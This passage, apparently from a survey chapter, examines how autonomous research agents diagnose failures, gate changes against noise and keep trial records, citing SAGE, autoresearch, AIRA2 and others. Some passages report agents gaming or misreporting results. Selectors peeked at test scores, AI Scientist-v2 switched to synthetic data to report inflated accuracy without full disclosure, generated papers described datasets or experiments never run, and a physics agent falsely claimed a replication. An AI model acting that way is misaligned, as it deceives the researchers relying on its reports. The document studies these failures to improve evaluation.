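SAGE next prompts a model to act as a senior researcher and propose three to five explanations for the failure. For each one, the model must cite evidence from the run, suggest a fix and classify the problem as one of method or experimental design. SAGE repeats the step if all the explanations fall into the same category or if the model cites no concrete evidence for one of them.

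A separate model call, instructed to be sceptical, checks each explanation against its evidence. It can change the explanation's category, and it assigns a severity between 0 and 1. SAGE acts on the explanation with the highest severity. The whole experiment used one underlying model, so the same model proposes and checks the explanations, and the verdict is still internal reflection. The evidence is external, but nothing outside the model confirms the chosen cause until the next run.

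Choosing by severity can also lead the agent to act on an unlikely cause. The critic is supposed to consider the evidence, but its scoring guide describes only how serious a fault would be. For example, a fatal flaw in the method might have severity 0.9 and a 20% chance of being the real cause, while a wrong setting has severity 0.45 and a 70% chance. SAGE would act on the fatal flaw if it used severity alone. Multiplying severity by probability gives 0.18 for the flaw and about 0.32 for the setting, so the agent would check the setting first.

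#### A fixed rule for the repair

The model that diagnoses the problem does not choose the repair. SAGE looks it up in a table:

| Severity | Fault in the method | Fault in the design |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Accept the result | Accept the result |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | Make a local fix, such as changing a setting | Make a local fix |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Keep the hypothesis and revise the method | Revise the baselines or measures |
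| 0.8 and above | Abandon the hypothesis | Overhaul the experiment |

The same diagnosis therefore always leads to the same repair, which makes SAGE's decisions easier for a person to audit. SAGE may make at most two major changes of direction. After that, it continues with its best measured result, or writes no paper if it has none. When it abandons a hypothesis, it stores a record of the failure and compares new hypotheses with that record.

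The repair for ML20 was to revise the method, which corrected the denominator. That label is a little odd, since a wrong denominator looks more like a coding error than an unsound method. But once a program produces any measurement, SAGE has only the two categories, so it must put a bug in one of them.

#### Protecting weak but valid results

An experiment can run correctly and find a small effect or none. A critic may label this a fatal failure, and the table would then make SAGE abandon a properly tested hypothesis. To prevent this, another model call uses the measurements to classify the run as valid or as having failed to execute, with a confidence between 0 and 1. If the verdict is "valid" with a confidence of at least 0.6, SAGE refines the hypothesis wherever it would have abandoned it, so it can still report a weak or negative finding.

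Across the 11 topics on which SAGE obtained measurements, this check overruled 11 decisions to abandon a hypothesis and let only three through. The critic's scores for faults in the method or code clustered between 0.95 and 1, so it treated nearly all of them as fatal. The check probably kept ML20's hypothesis from being abandoned.

Ma and colleagues also replayed the logged decisions with each severity threshold moved by 0.05 in either direction, and none of the 26 relevant decisions changed. This is only limited reassurance, because the design faults clustered at 0.72 and so almost no score was near a threshold. A critic that uses so few values also isn't measuring severity very finely.

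The check could also lead SAGE to keep a hypothesis it should reject. If a valid experiment contradicts the hypothesis, SAGE may keep revising the method until some version gives a favourable result. A designer who adopts the check should limit the number of revisions and have the agent report all of them.

#### Testing the explanations against each other

SAGE has a critic choose between explanations, but it doesn't run an experiment to separate them, and running that experiment is the main point of strong inference. One short run can be enough. In the training penalty example, the agent could set the penalty to an extremely high value. If accuracy stayed at 81.2%, the code would almost certainly be ignoring the setting. This test could save the agent from discarding a good idea.

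Sometimes the existing results are enough to diagnose a failure. On S01, a statistics topic, SAGE detected that supposedly different experimental conditions had produced bit-for-bit identical outputs. Conditions that really differ almost never do this, so the fault had to be in the program.

In other cases, the agent has to measure something new. *OR-Agent* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that designs rules for problems such as routing vehicles and coordinating simulated traffic. When the total score doesn't show why a rule failed, the agent can change the simulator's output to include variables that were previously hidden. For example, a low traffic score might come from collisions or from cars waiting for each other, and a record of each car's speed would help to distinguish the two.

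### How well SAGE worked

Ma and colleagues compared SAGE with a version of the same research system that used ordinary reflection instead of structured diagnosis, and with AI Scientist-v2, an earlier agent that takes a project from idea to paper. All three used the same model and budget on 12 topics in machine learning, statistics, quantum computing, biology and physics.

SAGE obtained usable measurements on 11 of 12 topics, while a simpler version with ordinary reflection did so on five. On the one topic where SAGE failed, it used up its repair attempts and wrote no paper, while the simpler version wrote one with unsupported claims. On ML20, SAGE measured all five forecasting methods, but the simpler version wrote code that left out the forecasting models and never recovered.

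A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then scored the code, results and paper from each project. It was not told which system had produced them. The overall score gives slightly more weight to the analysis of results than to either of the other two parts.

| Part of the project | SAGE | AI Scientist-v2 | Ordinary reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | 67.5 | 58.3 | 33.3 |
| Code execution | 62.5 | 51.7 | 20.8 |
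| Analysis of results | 34.6 | 39.2 | 21.7 |
| Overall | 52.0 | 48.2 | 24.8 |

The version with ordinary reflection wrote papers on only six topics and scored zero on the rest. Counting only the papers each system wrote, it averaged about 50 and SAGE averaged about 57. Most of the difference between their overall averages, 24.8 for ordinary reflection and 52.0 for SAGE, therefore comes from SAGE finishing more projects.

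#### What the comparison leaves unclear

The simpler version failed on P03, a physics topic, because the surrounding software crashed while generating code, and on S01 because a call to the model failed. Neither failure had anything to do with how it diagnosed problems, and Ma and colleagues say the two should not count against it. Without them, SAGE still leads, succeeding on nine topics out of ten against the simpler version's five, but the sample is small.

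The comparison also tests SAGE's diagnosis together with its separate repair path for programs that produce no measurements. On five topics, SAGE's first step was to supply a missing entry point. A simple rule to fix and rerun any program that produces no measurements might achieve much of the same improvement, without rival explanations or a second critic.

An experiment that removed parts of SAGE addresses this, though not very precisely. With only the repair path left, papers scored between 0 and 6 out of 10 on a rubric for autonomous research. They scored between 3 and 7 with one explanation instead of several, and between 5 and 7 without the separate critic. The full system scored between 5 and 8. The order supports the design, but a range gives little information about a typical paper. The full system's range also doesn't match the main results, in which one of SAGE's papers scored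 4 and one topic had no paper.

Nearly all these scores come from language models. On the rubric for autonomous research, Claude Opus 4.8 scored SAGE 1.75 points higher than the simpler version, but a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored it only 0.92 points higher. Papers also score higher on this rubric if they leave unverified numbers blank, which SAGE does by design.

A small human study gives the ranking some independent support. Three reviewers with doctorates in machine learning read papers on the six machine-learning topics without knowing which system wrote them. On average, they gave SAGE 5.67 out of 10, AI Scientist-v2 4.72 and the simpler version 3.00. The p-value for the comparison between SAGE and AI Scientist-v2 was 0.031, the lowest the test can give for six topics, so SAGE must have scored higher on every one.

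The papers that SAGE and the simpler version produced are still not good by ordinary standards. A model that judged them as conference submissions scored them all between 2 and 3 out of 10.

### Keeping the paper tied to the measurements

A paper can still be misleading after a correct diagnosis and repair, so before drafting, SAGE lists the measurements, conditions and comparisons that the paper may report. After drafting, a program compares every number in the tables with a register of measured values and replaces any number that has no match within 1% with dashes. SAGE also rejects drafts that contain no measurements or that name experimental conditions it never ran.

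This should catch most invented results. But the program looks for a match anywhere in the register, so it would probably miss two real numbers that had been swapped. It also checks only the tables, so the text can still describe an experiment that never happened. One of SAGE's papers described an experiment on Friedman-1, an artificial dataset, when the code had used California housing data. AI Scientist-v2 made similar mistakes. In one paper it described a standard set of physics simulators, but its code had fitted a simple formula to labels it had generated itself.

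The check can even make a paper worse. On B07, a biology topic, SAGE measured a simulated growth rate of 0.4678 per hour for *E. coli*. The paper's text reported this figure, but the program had blanked it in the table, and another table showed a blank cell in bold as the best result. The paper scored 5 out of 10. The simpler version measured nothing on this topic but openly presented its paper as a plan for an experiment, and it scored 6.

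Ma and colleagues suggest filling the tables directly from the register of measured values, which would remove this contradiction. The false descriptions of methods need a different check, such as a program that compares the datasets and software named in the text with those the code loaded. Statistical tests would be harder to verify this way, because code can load a library without using it correctly.

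### What a written diagnosis adds to the raw result

Shinn and colleagues tested fairly directly how much a written diagnosis helps an agent that already has the raw result, something SAGE's results don't show. On 100 questions about Wikipedia articles, one version of the agent saw the record of its last attempt before trying again, and another also wrote a reflection on it. The reflection raised accuracy by eight percentage points. Since both versions had the record, the gain probably came from interpreting it.

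#### Correct and incorrect evidence

*REFLEX* (Wang, 2026) tested whether a diagnosis must be based on the right evidence. REFLEX searches for short programs that control simple simulated machines. After each run, it draws a picture of how the machine moved. A critic that can read images describes what went wrong, its likely cause and a possible fix. A second model call, the actor, uses this diagnosis to write a new program, without access to the picture.

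In one example, a program had to swing a pendulum upright. The picture showed the pendulum rocking back and forth without rising above the horizontal. The critic concluded that the program was pushing against the natural swing and advised pushing in the direction of motion instead, which the actor could not have learned from a low score alone.

Wang then varied the information given to the critic on Acrobot, a control task in which a program must swing up two linked rods by applying force only at the joint between them. Wang ran each version ten times, and the table gives averages with standard errors.

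| What the critic received | Model calls needed to reach the target |
|---|---|
| The correct picture | 5.5 ± 1.6 |
| A blank picture | 9.5 ± 2.6 |
| No critic | 10.3 ± 3.3 |
| A picture of a different program's run | 14.7 ± 4.4 |

The critic nearly halved the number of calls when it had the right evidence and had almost no effect when it had none. The search took longer with evidence from the wrong run than without a critic. The averages are imprecise, but a related measure, the best score so far averaged over the whole search, was significantly better with the correct picture as evidence than under any other condition.

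This was a search for short control programs, a much simpler problem than open-ended research. The simulator gave a quick and reliable score, and every version eventually reached the target in all ten runs. Final scores did not differ significantly between the version with the correct picture and the version without a critic, so the diagnosis mainly made the search faster.

The comparison with no critic also changed two things at once, because removing the critic removed both the written diagnosis and the actor's only source of information from the picture. The difference between 5.5 and 10.3 calls therefore includes the effect of having that information. To isolate the effect of the written diagnosis, Wang would have had to compare an actor that received it with an otherwise identical actor that saw the picture directly.

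The critic also helped less consistently elsewhere in the study. When Wang limited the search on Acrobot to 20 calls, the versions with and without a critic each solved the task in six of ten runs. With a limit of 100 calls, REFLEX needed a median of 13 calls, while the version without a critic needed 28. The critic sometimes misread which way the joints were moving when the rods overlapped in the picture, and nobody systematically checked whether its diagnoses were right.

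#### When removing reflection did little harm

Woo, Lee and Huang (2026) tested reflection in *YouRA*, an agent that carries out whole machine-learning projects. YouRA first tries to repair a failed experiment in place. If that doesn't work, it records the failure and chooses between redesigning the hypothesis and starting again with a new research question.

In one such record, a method reached 71.3% accuracy on the worst-performing group in the data, compared with 78.6% for the baseline. The diagnosis was that a fixed threshold broke down for small groups and noisy labels, and the proposed next step was a threshold that adapts to the data. The agent reads such records before it debates new hypotheses.

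Woo and colleagues removed the redesigns, the restarts and the reuse of these lessons. They compared this version with the full system on ten tasks with three models, which gave 30 pairs of papers. Four language models scored the papers from 1 to 10. Removing reflection lowered the average score by 0.87 points (p = 0.007). But the full system did better in only 17 of the 30 pairs, worse in 11 and the same in two, a split that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.345).

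The average fell because the differences tended to be larger when reflection helped than when it hurt. One pair of papers per task and model can't show which projects will benefit, since two runs of the same system could also differ. The drop was largest with the weakest of the three models, at 1.13 points, and smallest with Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 0.63. Woo and colleagues think a stronger model partly makes up for the missing component.

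YouRA also rarely chose to redesign rather than restart. In the full system's 30 projects, it went beyond local repair 86 times, and 81 of these were restarts. The experiment is therefore better evidence on whether an agent should start again and remember what failed than on whether it can diagnose a fault precisely. SAGE's critic showed a similar tendency. It chose to abandon 14 hypotheses, but the check on valid results blocked 11 of those decisions.

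#### When the feedback already identifies the error

Reflection adds less when the external feedback is very specific. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) asked models to infer a hidden regular expression (a pattern that describes a set of strings) from examples. For example, (ab)* describes the empty string, "ab", "abab" and so on.

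An exact checker compared each proposed pattern with the hidden one and returned counterexamples, strings that the proposal handled wrongly. It grouped similar counterexamples into clusters. For instance, the cluster S[0-9]#run covers ten strings, including "S2#run" and "S8#run", that fail for the same reason.

The full agent added a reflection step and a repair loop. In the reflection step, it wrote one to three sentences on why its last pattern had failed. The repair loop also used external feedback, because a program tested each new pattern against all the examples so far. The agent could retry up to three times before submitting a pattern.

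Liu and colleagues tried each version once on every pattern. The table shows how many patterns each version solved, calculated from their success rates, and leaves out the easiest group, which every version solved completely.

| Version | Patterns found, out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Random examples, no counterexamples | 39 |
| Clustered counterexamples | 71 |
| Clustered counterexamples and reflection | 76 |
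| Clustered counterexamples and repair loop | 86 |
| Clustered counterexamples, reflection and repair loop | 86 |
| Individual counterexamples, reflection and repair loop | 67 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that reflection and the repair loop both contribute, but these totals give clear evidence only for the repair loop. With the repair loop in place, reflection made no difference overall. It gained three of the simpler patterns and lost three of those with richer syntax, and with one attempt per pattern, either difference could be chance. Grouping the counterexamples mattered far more. Returning them individually reduced the total from 86 to 67.

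This makes sense because a counterexample already identifies the error. If the checker reports that a pattern wrongly accepts "abb", explaining that the pattern is too permissive adds very little. By contrast, without an explanation, the actor in REFLEX would have received only a few summary figures.

Designers should therefore probably improve the feedback, where they can, before adding another round of reflection. In the ML20 case, testing the MASE calculation on a forecast that copied last season's values would have given a result other than the expected 1, immediately exposing the wrong denominator.

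A diagnosis also uses model calls that could go to more attempts. REFLEX spent about 40% of its calls on the critic. With a budget of 50 calls on a simulated moon landing, it tested an average of 27 programs, compared with 48 without the critic, but still made faster progress. This trade-off is even better when each experiment is slow or expensive.

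## Deciding which changes to keep

After an agent diagnoses a problem, makes a change and reruns the experiment, it has to decide whether to keep the change. The measured gate in the sign-up experiment used an exact count, but most measurements vary from run to run, so a gate can easily keep a change that scored better only by chance.

### Keep it or undo it

The simplest rule is to keep a change if the score improves and undo it otherwise. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program built around this rule. An agent edits one file, the training script of a small language model, and each experiment is a complete training run that lasts exactly five minutes. Garry's List explains that the score is validation bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts text outside its training data, with lower scores being better. The score does not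 depend on the model's vocabulary, so the agent can compare very different designs.

In outline, the loop works like this:

```
best = score(program)
repeat until told to stop:
    edit the program
    new = score(program)      # five minutes of training
    if new is better than best:
        best = new
    else:
        restore the previous version
```

A plain text file specifies what the agent should do, what it should leave alone and when it should stop, according to Fortune (2026). Some critics objected that Karpathy had mostly rediscovered AutoML, the older practice of using software to search for good model designs and settings. The fixed time limit makes experiments on one machine directly comparable, but according to a guide from the software company Verdent, a different graphics processor would lead the agent to a different design.

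The rule can produce real improvements. Karpathy also maintains nanochat, a program for training small chat models. *Auto-research*, by the newsletter writer adlrocha, reports that changes found by autoresearch cut the time nanochat needs to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. This is reassuring because the agent had optimised a different measure.

Some gains did not last, however. In one early run, the final change the agent kept was switching the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, from 42 to 137. The new seed did not help in a later run, and Karpathy commented that "these things are fragile."

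### What noise does to the rule

Suppose an agent tries 100 changes to a classifier with a true accuracy of 80%, and none of the changes has any effect. Each measured score varies around 80% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. On average, the highest of the 100 scores will be about 2.5 standard deviations above 80%, so the best change will appear to raise accuracy to about 81.3%.

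A statistical test reduces the problem but does not remove it. A one-sided test at the 5% level accepts a change if its score is more than 1.645s above the baseline, which here means above 80.8%. About five of the 100 useless changes will pass, and the chance that at least one will is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

Autoresearch's rule compares each score with the best so far, so every lucky result it keeps makes the next change harder to accept. It would keep four or five of the 100 useless changes. After all 100, the recorded best would be about 81.3%, although the true accuracy would still be 80%.

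If the agent then found a real improvement of half a point, the new version would have only about a 7% chance of beating the record, because it would have to score another 0.75 points above its true accuracy. Noise therefore makes the gate accept useless changes early on and reject good ones later. Rerunning the current best version and using its new average as the baseline would fix the second problem.

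The same calculation gives a rough check on autoresearch. In the run shown at its launch, the agent kept 15 of 83 changes, according to Garry's List. Noise alone would have led it to keep about four, so most of the 15 probably helped, but the scores don't show which ones.

### Repairing the rule

The table compares several gates on the same 100 useless changes and shows each gate's chance of keeping a change with a real gain of s. The baseline is known exactly. The last column counts the runs each gate would use on the useless changes.

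| Gate | Useless changes kept | Chance of keeping a real gain of s | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, any gain over the baseline | 50 | 84% | 100 |
| One run, 5% test | 5 | 26% | 100 |
| Four runs, 5% test on their average | 5 | 64% | 400 |
| One run with any gain, then four new runs and a 5% test | 2.5 | 54% | 300 |
| One run and a 5% test, then four new runs and a 5% test | 0.25 | 17% | 120 |
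| One run, 0.05% test | 0.05 | 1% | 100 |
| Sixteen runs, 0.05% test on their average | 0.05 | 76% | 1,600 |

#### Repeated runs

The average of n independent runs has a standard deviation of s/√n, so halving the noise takes four times as many runs. With the 5% test, the extra runs make the gate much better at detecting real gains. It still accepts five useless changes, though with smaller apparent gains, because the test lets through 5% of useless changes however precise the scores are.

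To keep fewer useless changes, the agent can rerun the promising ones and judge them only by their new scores. Their first scores tend to be too high, because the agent picked these changes for scoring well.

An agent can also repeat a run and still report the results misleadingly. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) describes an agent that spent about 20 hours improving the precision of a magnetic resonance measurement. The agent claimed to have replicated its record, but the claim failed a check. The best result was one of ten runs at identical settings, and drift in the apparatus had limited the precision of the other nine. The researchers therefore report the median as well as the best result.

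#### Fresh random seeds

If an agent repeats a training run without changing the model's random starting weights, the scores may be almost the same, and the agent would underestimate the noise. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, measured this noise after testing several changes to a small language model. One had improved the result by 0.3% and the best by only 2%, so Thomas trained seven more models to find out how much of this could be chance. The starting weights affected the result quite a lot, but when they stayed the same, the randomness in the rest of training made little difference.

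Some competitions already guard against lucky seeds. One is the nanoGPT speedrun, where people compete to train a small language model efficiently. According to Prime Intellect, an AI company, results in one track must clear a statistical noise floor to prevent "seed hacking", or trying seeds until one gives a good score.

Each new seed requires another full run. A designer can avoid some of these runs by running the unchanged program several times at the start and using the spread of its scores to judge later changes. Eight runs are enough to estimate the standard deviation to within roughly 27%, which is precise enough to judge whether a 0.3% gain stands out from the noise. The designer should measure the noise again after any major change to the program, since a new design may be less stable.

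#### A final check on held-out data

Rerunning with fresh seeds can't correct for luck in the choice of validation questions. If those questions happen to suit one method, that method will benefit in every run. Testing the final choice on held-out data can reveal this, and it gives a fair estimate of the chosen method's performance because those data played no part in choosing it.

The agent can't train on these data, and it needs a lot of them to confirm a small gain. At 80% accuracy, a score on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, which is too large to confirm a half-point gain. Reducing the error to 0.25 points would take 25,600 questions. The agent needs fewer if it compares the old and new versions on the same questions, because some of the random variation then affects both scores equally.

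#### A limit on the number of looks

Limiting how often the agent can check its changes on held-out data keeps it from adapting to those checks, but it may then run many trials pursuing an apparent improvement before a check shows that the improvement isn't real.

Another option is to make the test stricter as the number of changes grows. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests, so for 100 changes the 5% level becomes 0.05%. This reduces the chance of accepting even one useless change to about 5%. But with one run per change, the gate would accept a real gain of s only 1% of the time. Raising this to 76% would take 16 runs per change.

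Limiting the number of held-out checks makes more sense than limiting the number of trials. The best of ten useless changes still appears to gain 1.5s, and an agent that tries only ten changes will find fewer real improvements.

### How often agents choose the wrong winner

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) measured how much performance agents lose by choosing programs by validation score. The study used 22 competitions from MLE-bench, a benchmark of past contests from the website Kaggle in which agents can win medals. Each agent wrote and tested many candidate programs over 24 hours, then submitted the one with the highest validation score.

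If the agents had submitted whichever of their candidate programs scored highest on the hidden test data, their medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher, depending on the search method. This is a large loss, since the best agent's actual rate was 47.7%.

The 9 to 13 points are an upper limit on what a better final choice could achieve. Test scores are partly luck, and choosing the highest one favors lucky results. A real agent also couldn't choose this way and still use the same test data for an unbiased evaluation.

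Toledo and colleagues also let the test score guide the whole search. For the two agents with more exploratory search methods, this worked no better than using the test score only for the final choice. For the two greedy agents, which always built on the current best candidate, using it only for the final choice achieved more than 60% of the possible gain. Submitting the three candidates with the highest validation scores and counting only the best improved performance by about 10%. A research agent could send its three best candidates to the final check, though this would slightly inflate the winner's score.

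#### Noise or memorisation

As the search continued, one greedy agent's validation results kept improving while its test results levelled off and then fell slightly. Toledo and colleagues suspected that the agent had overfitted its programs to the validation data. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping team, tested this explanation.

In the earlier setup, agents wrote their own validation procedures and could split the data differently for each candidate, so one program might beat another because it got an easier split. In one case, a bug gave a perfect validation score regardless of the data, and the search stalled because no later program could beat that score.

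AIRA2 fixes the split of the labelled data before the search starts, with 80% for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% to choose the final program. A separate process scores the programs, and the agent sees only the scores on the search data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the system on 30 Kaggle competitions with and without this procedure. The table shows its average percentile rank on the competition leaderboards.

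| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed split, scored outside the agent | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agent's own validation procedure | 56.8 | 56.3 |

With the fixed split, choosing the final program by its search score worked almost as well as using the separate 10%. If the agent had adapted to the search data, the search score should have been a much worse guide. The researchers conclude that inconsistent evaluation caused most of the earlier decline. Because the new procedure introduced the fixed split and outside scoring together, the comparison can't separate their effects.

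This also bears on autoresearch, which runs hundreds of experiments against the same validation data. adlrocha treats the possible effect as an open question. The AIRA2 result suggests that a fixed validation set can withstand a lot of reuse, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

#### When the selector can see the test data

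A final check works only if the agent chooses its winner before seeing the test results. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether two research agents did so. The agents were AI Scientist-v2, which the previous section compared with SAGE, and a similar system, Agent Laboratory. Both use a language model to compare finished experiments and choose which to develop or report.

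For each of 20 projects, the researchers gave the selector five candidates, ranked in the same order by their training, validation and test results. They then reversed the ranking by test results and left everything else unchanged. A selector that ignored test scores would have made the same choices both times. Each agent made 200 choices under each condition.

| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original | AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
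|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both selectors clearly used the test scores. The reversed results were artificial, and a careful person might also hesitate to choose a program with excellent validation results and terrible test results. But once a selector has used the test score, that score is no longer a fair estimate of how well the chosen program will perform. The simplest fix is to withhold test results until the agent has made its choice.

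Luo and colleagues also found that the agents sometimes changed the test. In another experiment, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, which should have limited accuracy to about 80% or 70%. AI Scientist-v2 still reported at least 97% in four of 20 runs. In those runs it had used a smaller or synthetic dataset, and the final papers did not always disclose this. Scores from different data can't be compared fairly, so a gate should check that the data are the same before it checks for improvement.

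### Rejecting a favourable result

In the diamond study, the first run met every accuracy criterion but failed its controls, so it counted as inconclusive under the gate's rule. Mansouri and colleagues describe this rule in detail.

#### The criteria

The agents summarised the four withheld sequences in a single number, the contrast S, and used their law to calculate a predicted contrast P. S had to be within 20% of P. Each of the four measurements also had to differ from its prediction by less than 30% of P. Each of these five requirements had an upper and a lower limit, making ten criteria. The agents had to be 99% confident that each criterion held, after allowing for measurement noise.

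The ten criteria made the test harder to pass because the result had to meet all of them. If an agent could claim success by passing any one of ten independent 5% tests, a useless change would have a 40% chance of succeeding. Here, if the law had been wrong by more than the permitted amount on even one criterion, it would have had at most about a 1% chance of passing all ten.

The first run failed two of the controls, which checked the phase shift across all the sequences and for a single reference pulse. A third control compared two settings without microwave pulses, which should have given the same signal. The agents set the limits so that a sound experiment would fail each control only about once in 10,000 runs, so chance was a very unlikely explanation for the two failures.

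A run that failed a control could not count for or against the law, because drift can make a correct prediction look wrong as easily as the reverse. The agents also tested the decision rule on a simulated instrument, with 20,000 runs per case. One case included a deliberate error in the phase of a target pulse.

#### The repeat

The first run had alternated between two programs every ten minutes. To deal with the drift, the agents replaced them with a single program that changed the phase on alternate passes through the sequences, so the drift affected both phases almost equally. The new run collected data in 720 blocks of 30 seconds, in a partly randomised order.

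The criteria stayed the same, and the agents treated the two pilot runs as tests of the procedure, so neither could count as evidence for the law. During another preliminary check, a number became too large for the computer's integer format, which made it impossible to calculate a standard error. The experimentalist corrected the calculation and reanalysed the same data against the same limit.

In the final run, the agents recorded their predictions after collecting the data but before calculating any of the withheld results. The measured contrast was 40.0 thousandths of a count per shot, well within the 20% limits around the prediction (about 31.8 to 47.6).

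Repeating an experiment can introduce bias. If an agent retests every change that fails a test with a 5% false-positive rate, a useless change has a 9.75% chance of passing. The diamond agents did the opposite and repeated a run whose result they liked.

The raw photon counts stayed on the instrument's computer, and the principal investigator judged the experiment from the experimentalist's reports, so a mistake in those reports could have affected the decision. A single study also can't show how reliably agents would follow such a rule when a result seemed to confirm their theory.

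### Where reflection belongs in the gate

Before the gate accepts a gain, the critic should list other possible explanations for it. In a training experiment, the new version may have had a lucky seed, used different data or fitted more training steps into the time limit. The agent can check these explanations by running the program with fresh seeds, comparing the data files or giving both versions the same number of steps. It should decide in advance which results would count against the change.

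An agent can also use reflection to consider drawbacks that the score doesn't measure. Verdent notes that autoresearch's instructions tell the agent not to keep a tiny gain that adds ugly complexity. The rule is sensible because such a gain may well be noise, and the extra code will make later changes harder.

But reflection shouldn't overrule the measurement. An agent can nearly always find a reason why a good idea scored badly, such as an unlucky seed or too little training, and it will sometimes be right. When it doubts a bad score, it should request another run under rules fixed beforehand, and the gate should average all valid runs instead of keeping the best one. A critic that doubts a favourable result should also ask for another test before rejecting the change. A quick test would have saved the two edits that the judge in the sign-up experiment rejected over suspected broken links.

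After several rejected changes in a row, reflection can help the agent decide whether to search elsewhere. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks and found that a simple greedy agent did almost as well as the best agent that explored several lines of work. Greedy search tended to work better when there were many possible improvements, and broader search when there were few. A seventh agent, which started with greedy search and explored more widely once progress stalled, outperformed all six. Before switching, an agent should rerun its current best version, since a single lucky score can make progress look stalled.

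## Recording results and checking that the agent learns from them

When a change fails the gate, the agent restores the previous version of its code and the change disappears. Rejected changes contain much of what the agent has found out, so it needs a trial record, a stored log of earlier proposals, results and failures that it reads before its next proposal. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that used the usual arrangement over about ten weeks and 150 computing jobs, removing rejected ideas from its code but keeping them in its log.

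A designer has to test whether logged results change the agent's behaviour, because the agent can quote an earlier result and then do what it would have done without it.

### What to record

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a detailed trial record in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*. One of their tasks was Parameter Golf, a public contest to train a small language model that predicts text well. The program and model together must fit into 16 megabytes, and training and evaluation may each take up to ten minutes on eight graphics processors. The score is in bits per byte, as in autoresearch, so lower is better.

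The table paraphrases what the record would contain for trial 587, which scored well but exceeded the size limit. The last column gives the best source for each entry.

| Field | Entry | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | An extra penalty, applied only while the model adapts during evaluation, will improve the score | Agent, before the run |
| Expected effect | A number with a plus or minus sign | Agent, before the run |
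| Change | The edited lines and the version they started from | Software that compares the files |
| Score | 1.072431 | Evaluator |
| Status | Too large | Evaluator |
| Cause of failure | 2,056 bytes over the limit | Evaluator |
| Interpretation | The idea is worth keeping if the program can save space elsewhere | Agent, after the run |

In trial 596, the agents kept the penalty, saved the necessary bytes elsewhere and set a new record of 1.072251. They would probably have dropped the idea if the earlier log entry had contained only the word "failed".

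Another of their tasks was to train an image classifier to at least 96% accuracy as quickly as possible. Trial 60 took 25.17 seconds but reached only 95.956%. Trial 70 used the same settings with a shorter warm-up phase and passed, reaching 96.008% in 25.15 seconds. The two accuracies differ by about five images in 10,000, so luck may have helped. But without a record of the exact shortfall, the agents would have had little reason to return to that design.

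The status needs more than two values. Ning and colleagues use nine, which separate a valid run without improvement from a crash, an oversized program or a run that exceeded its time limit. One value covers failures of the surrounding software. The agents' list of recent activity omits those trials because they carry no information about the idea being tested. After a crash, the next agent sees the final error message and the line of the training program that led to it.

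### Keeping measurements apart from interpretations

The evaluator's entries in this record are external feedback, and the agent's are internal reflection. The agent's conclusion that "penalties don't help" is a guess that a later trial may overturn, but the measured accuracy of 81.2% for a particular program and dataset will remain true. An agent that stores only its guess can't check it against the results. The household, shopping and science agents described earlier mostly did worse when they could consult both their own stored rules and the raw records than when they had the raw records alone.

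The evaluator should write the measurements to a file that the agent can read but not edit, adding new rows without changing old ones. The agent can keep its interpretations in a second file and list the trials that support each one. If a trial later turns out to be invalid, a program can find every interpretation that depends on it.

However, agents may not look at the numbers they record. *Auto-RecSys* (2026), which describes an agent that improves recommendation models, reports that the agent seldom consulted numerical records and preferred instructions in ordinary language. Its written "playbook" of practical lessons seems to have helped, as five of the last six of its 31 iterations needed no major repair. In the main run by Ning and colleagues, by contrast, 57.9% of the agents' readable shell commands were aimed at the record files.

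Designers can allow for both habits by having a program add the important rows to the prompt as short lines of text. Ning and colleagues' prompts include the best results and the ten most recent trials, with a line for each giving its status, score and hypothesis.

### What the record was worth

Ning and colleagues ran Parameter Golf with and without the record to measure its benefit. Ten agents, all using Claude Opus 4.7, each worked on one aspect of the program. In the run without the record, the agents could not see the list of best results, the summary of earlier ideas or the recent trials, and the software blocked commands to open those files. The agents still had the current best program, its score and the background notes people had prepared before the run. They could also learn from their own trials within a session.

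Each version ran 200 trials. The table also includes ten agents that had the record but no specialities.

| Version | Valid improvements | Final score | Reduction in score | Trials over the evaluation time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists with the record | 16 | 1.0731 | 0.73% | 19.0% |
| Specialists without the record | 3 | 1.0774 | 0.33% | 61.5% |
| Identical agents with the record | 10 | 1.0745 | 0.60% | 59.0% |

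The specialists without the record made their last improvement at trial 75 and then ran 125 more trials without another.

Much of the difference may come from not knowing that the best program already used nearly all of the ten minutes allowed for evaluation, so many additions pushed it over the limit. The specialists without the record exceeded it in 123 of their 200 trials, and a one-line warning in the prompt might have prevented many of these overruns. But the record probably helped in other ways too, because the identical agents, which had this fact in their record but apparently did not act on it, exceeded the limit almost as often and still made ten improvements.

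Each row is a single run, so the experiment doesn't show how much the totals would vary by chance. The 200 trials in a run are not independent, since one early discovery can make a series of improvements possible. Any valid score below the previous best counted as an improvement, so noise may explain a few of them. The starting score of 1.0810 was the contest's public figure, not a new measurement on the same machines. This could shift both percentages, but it would not affect the difference of about 0.4% between the two final scores.

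### Lessons that agents ignore

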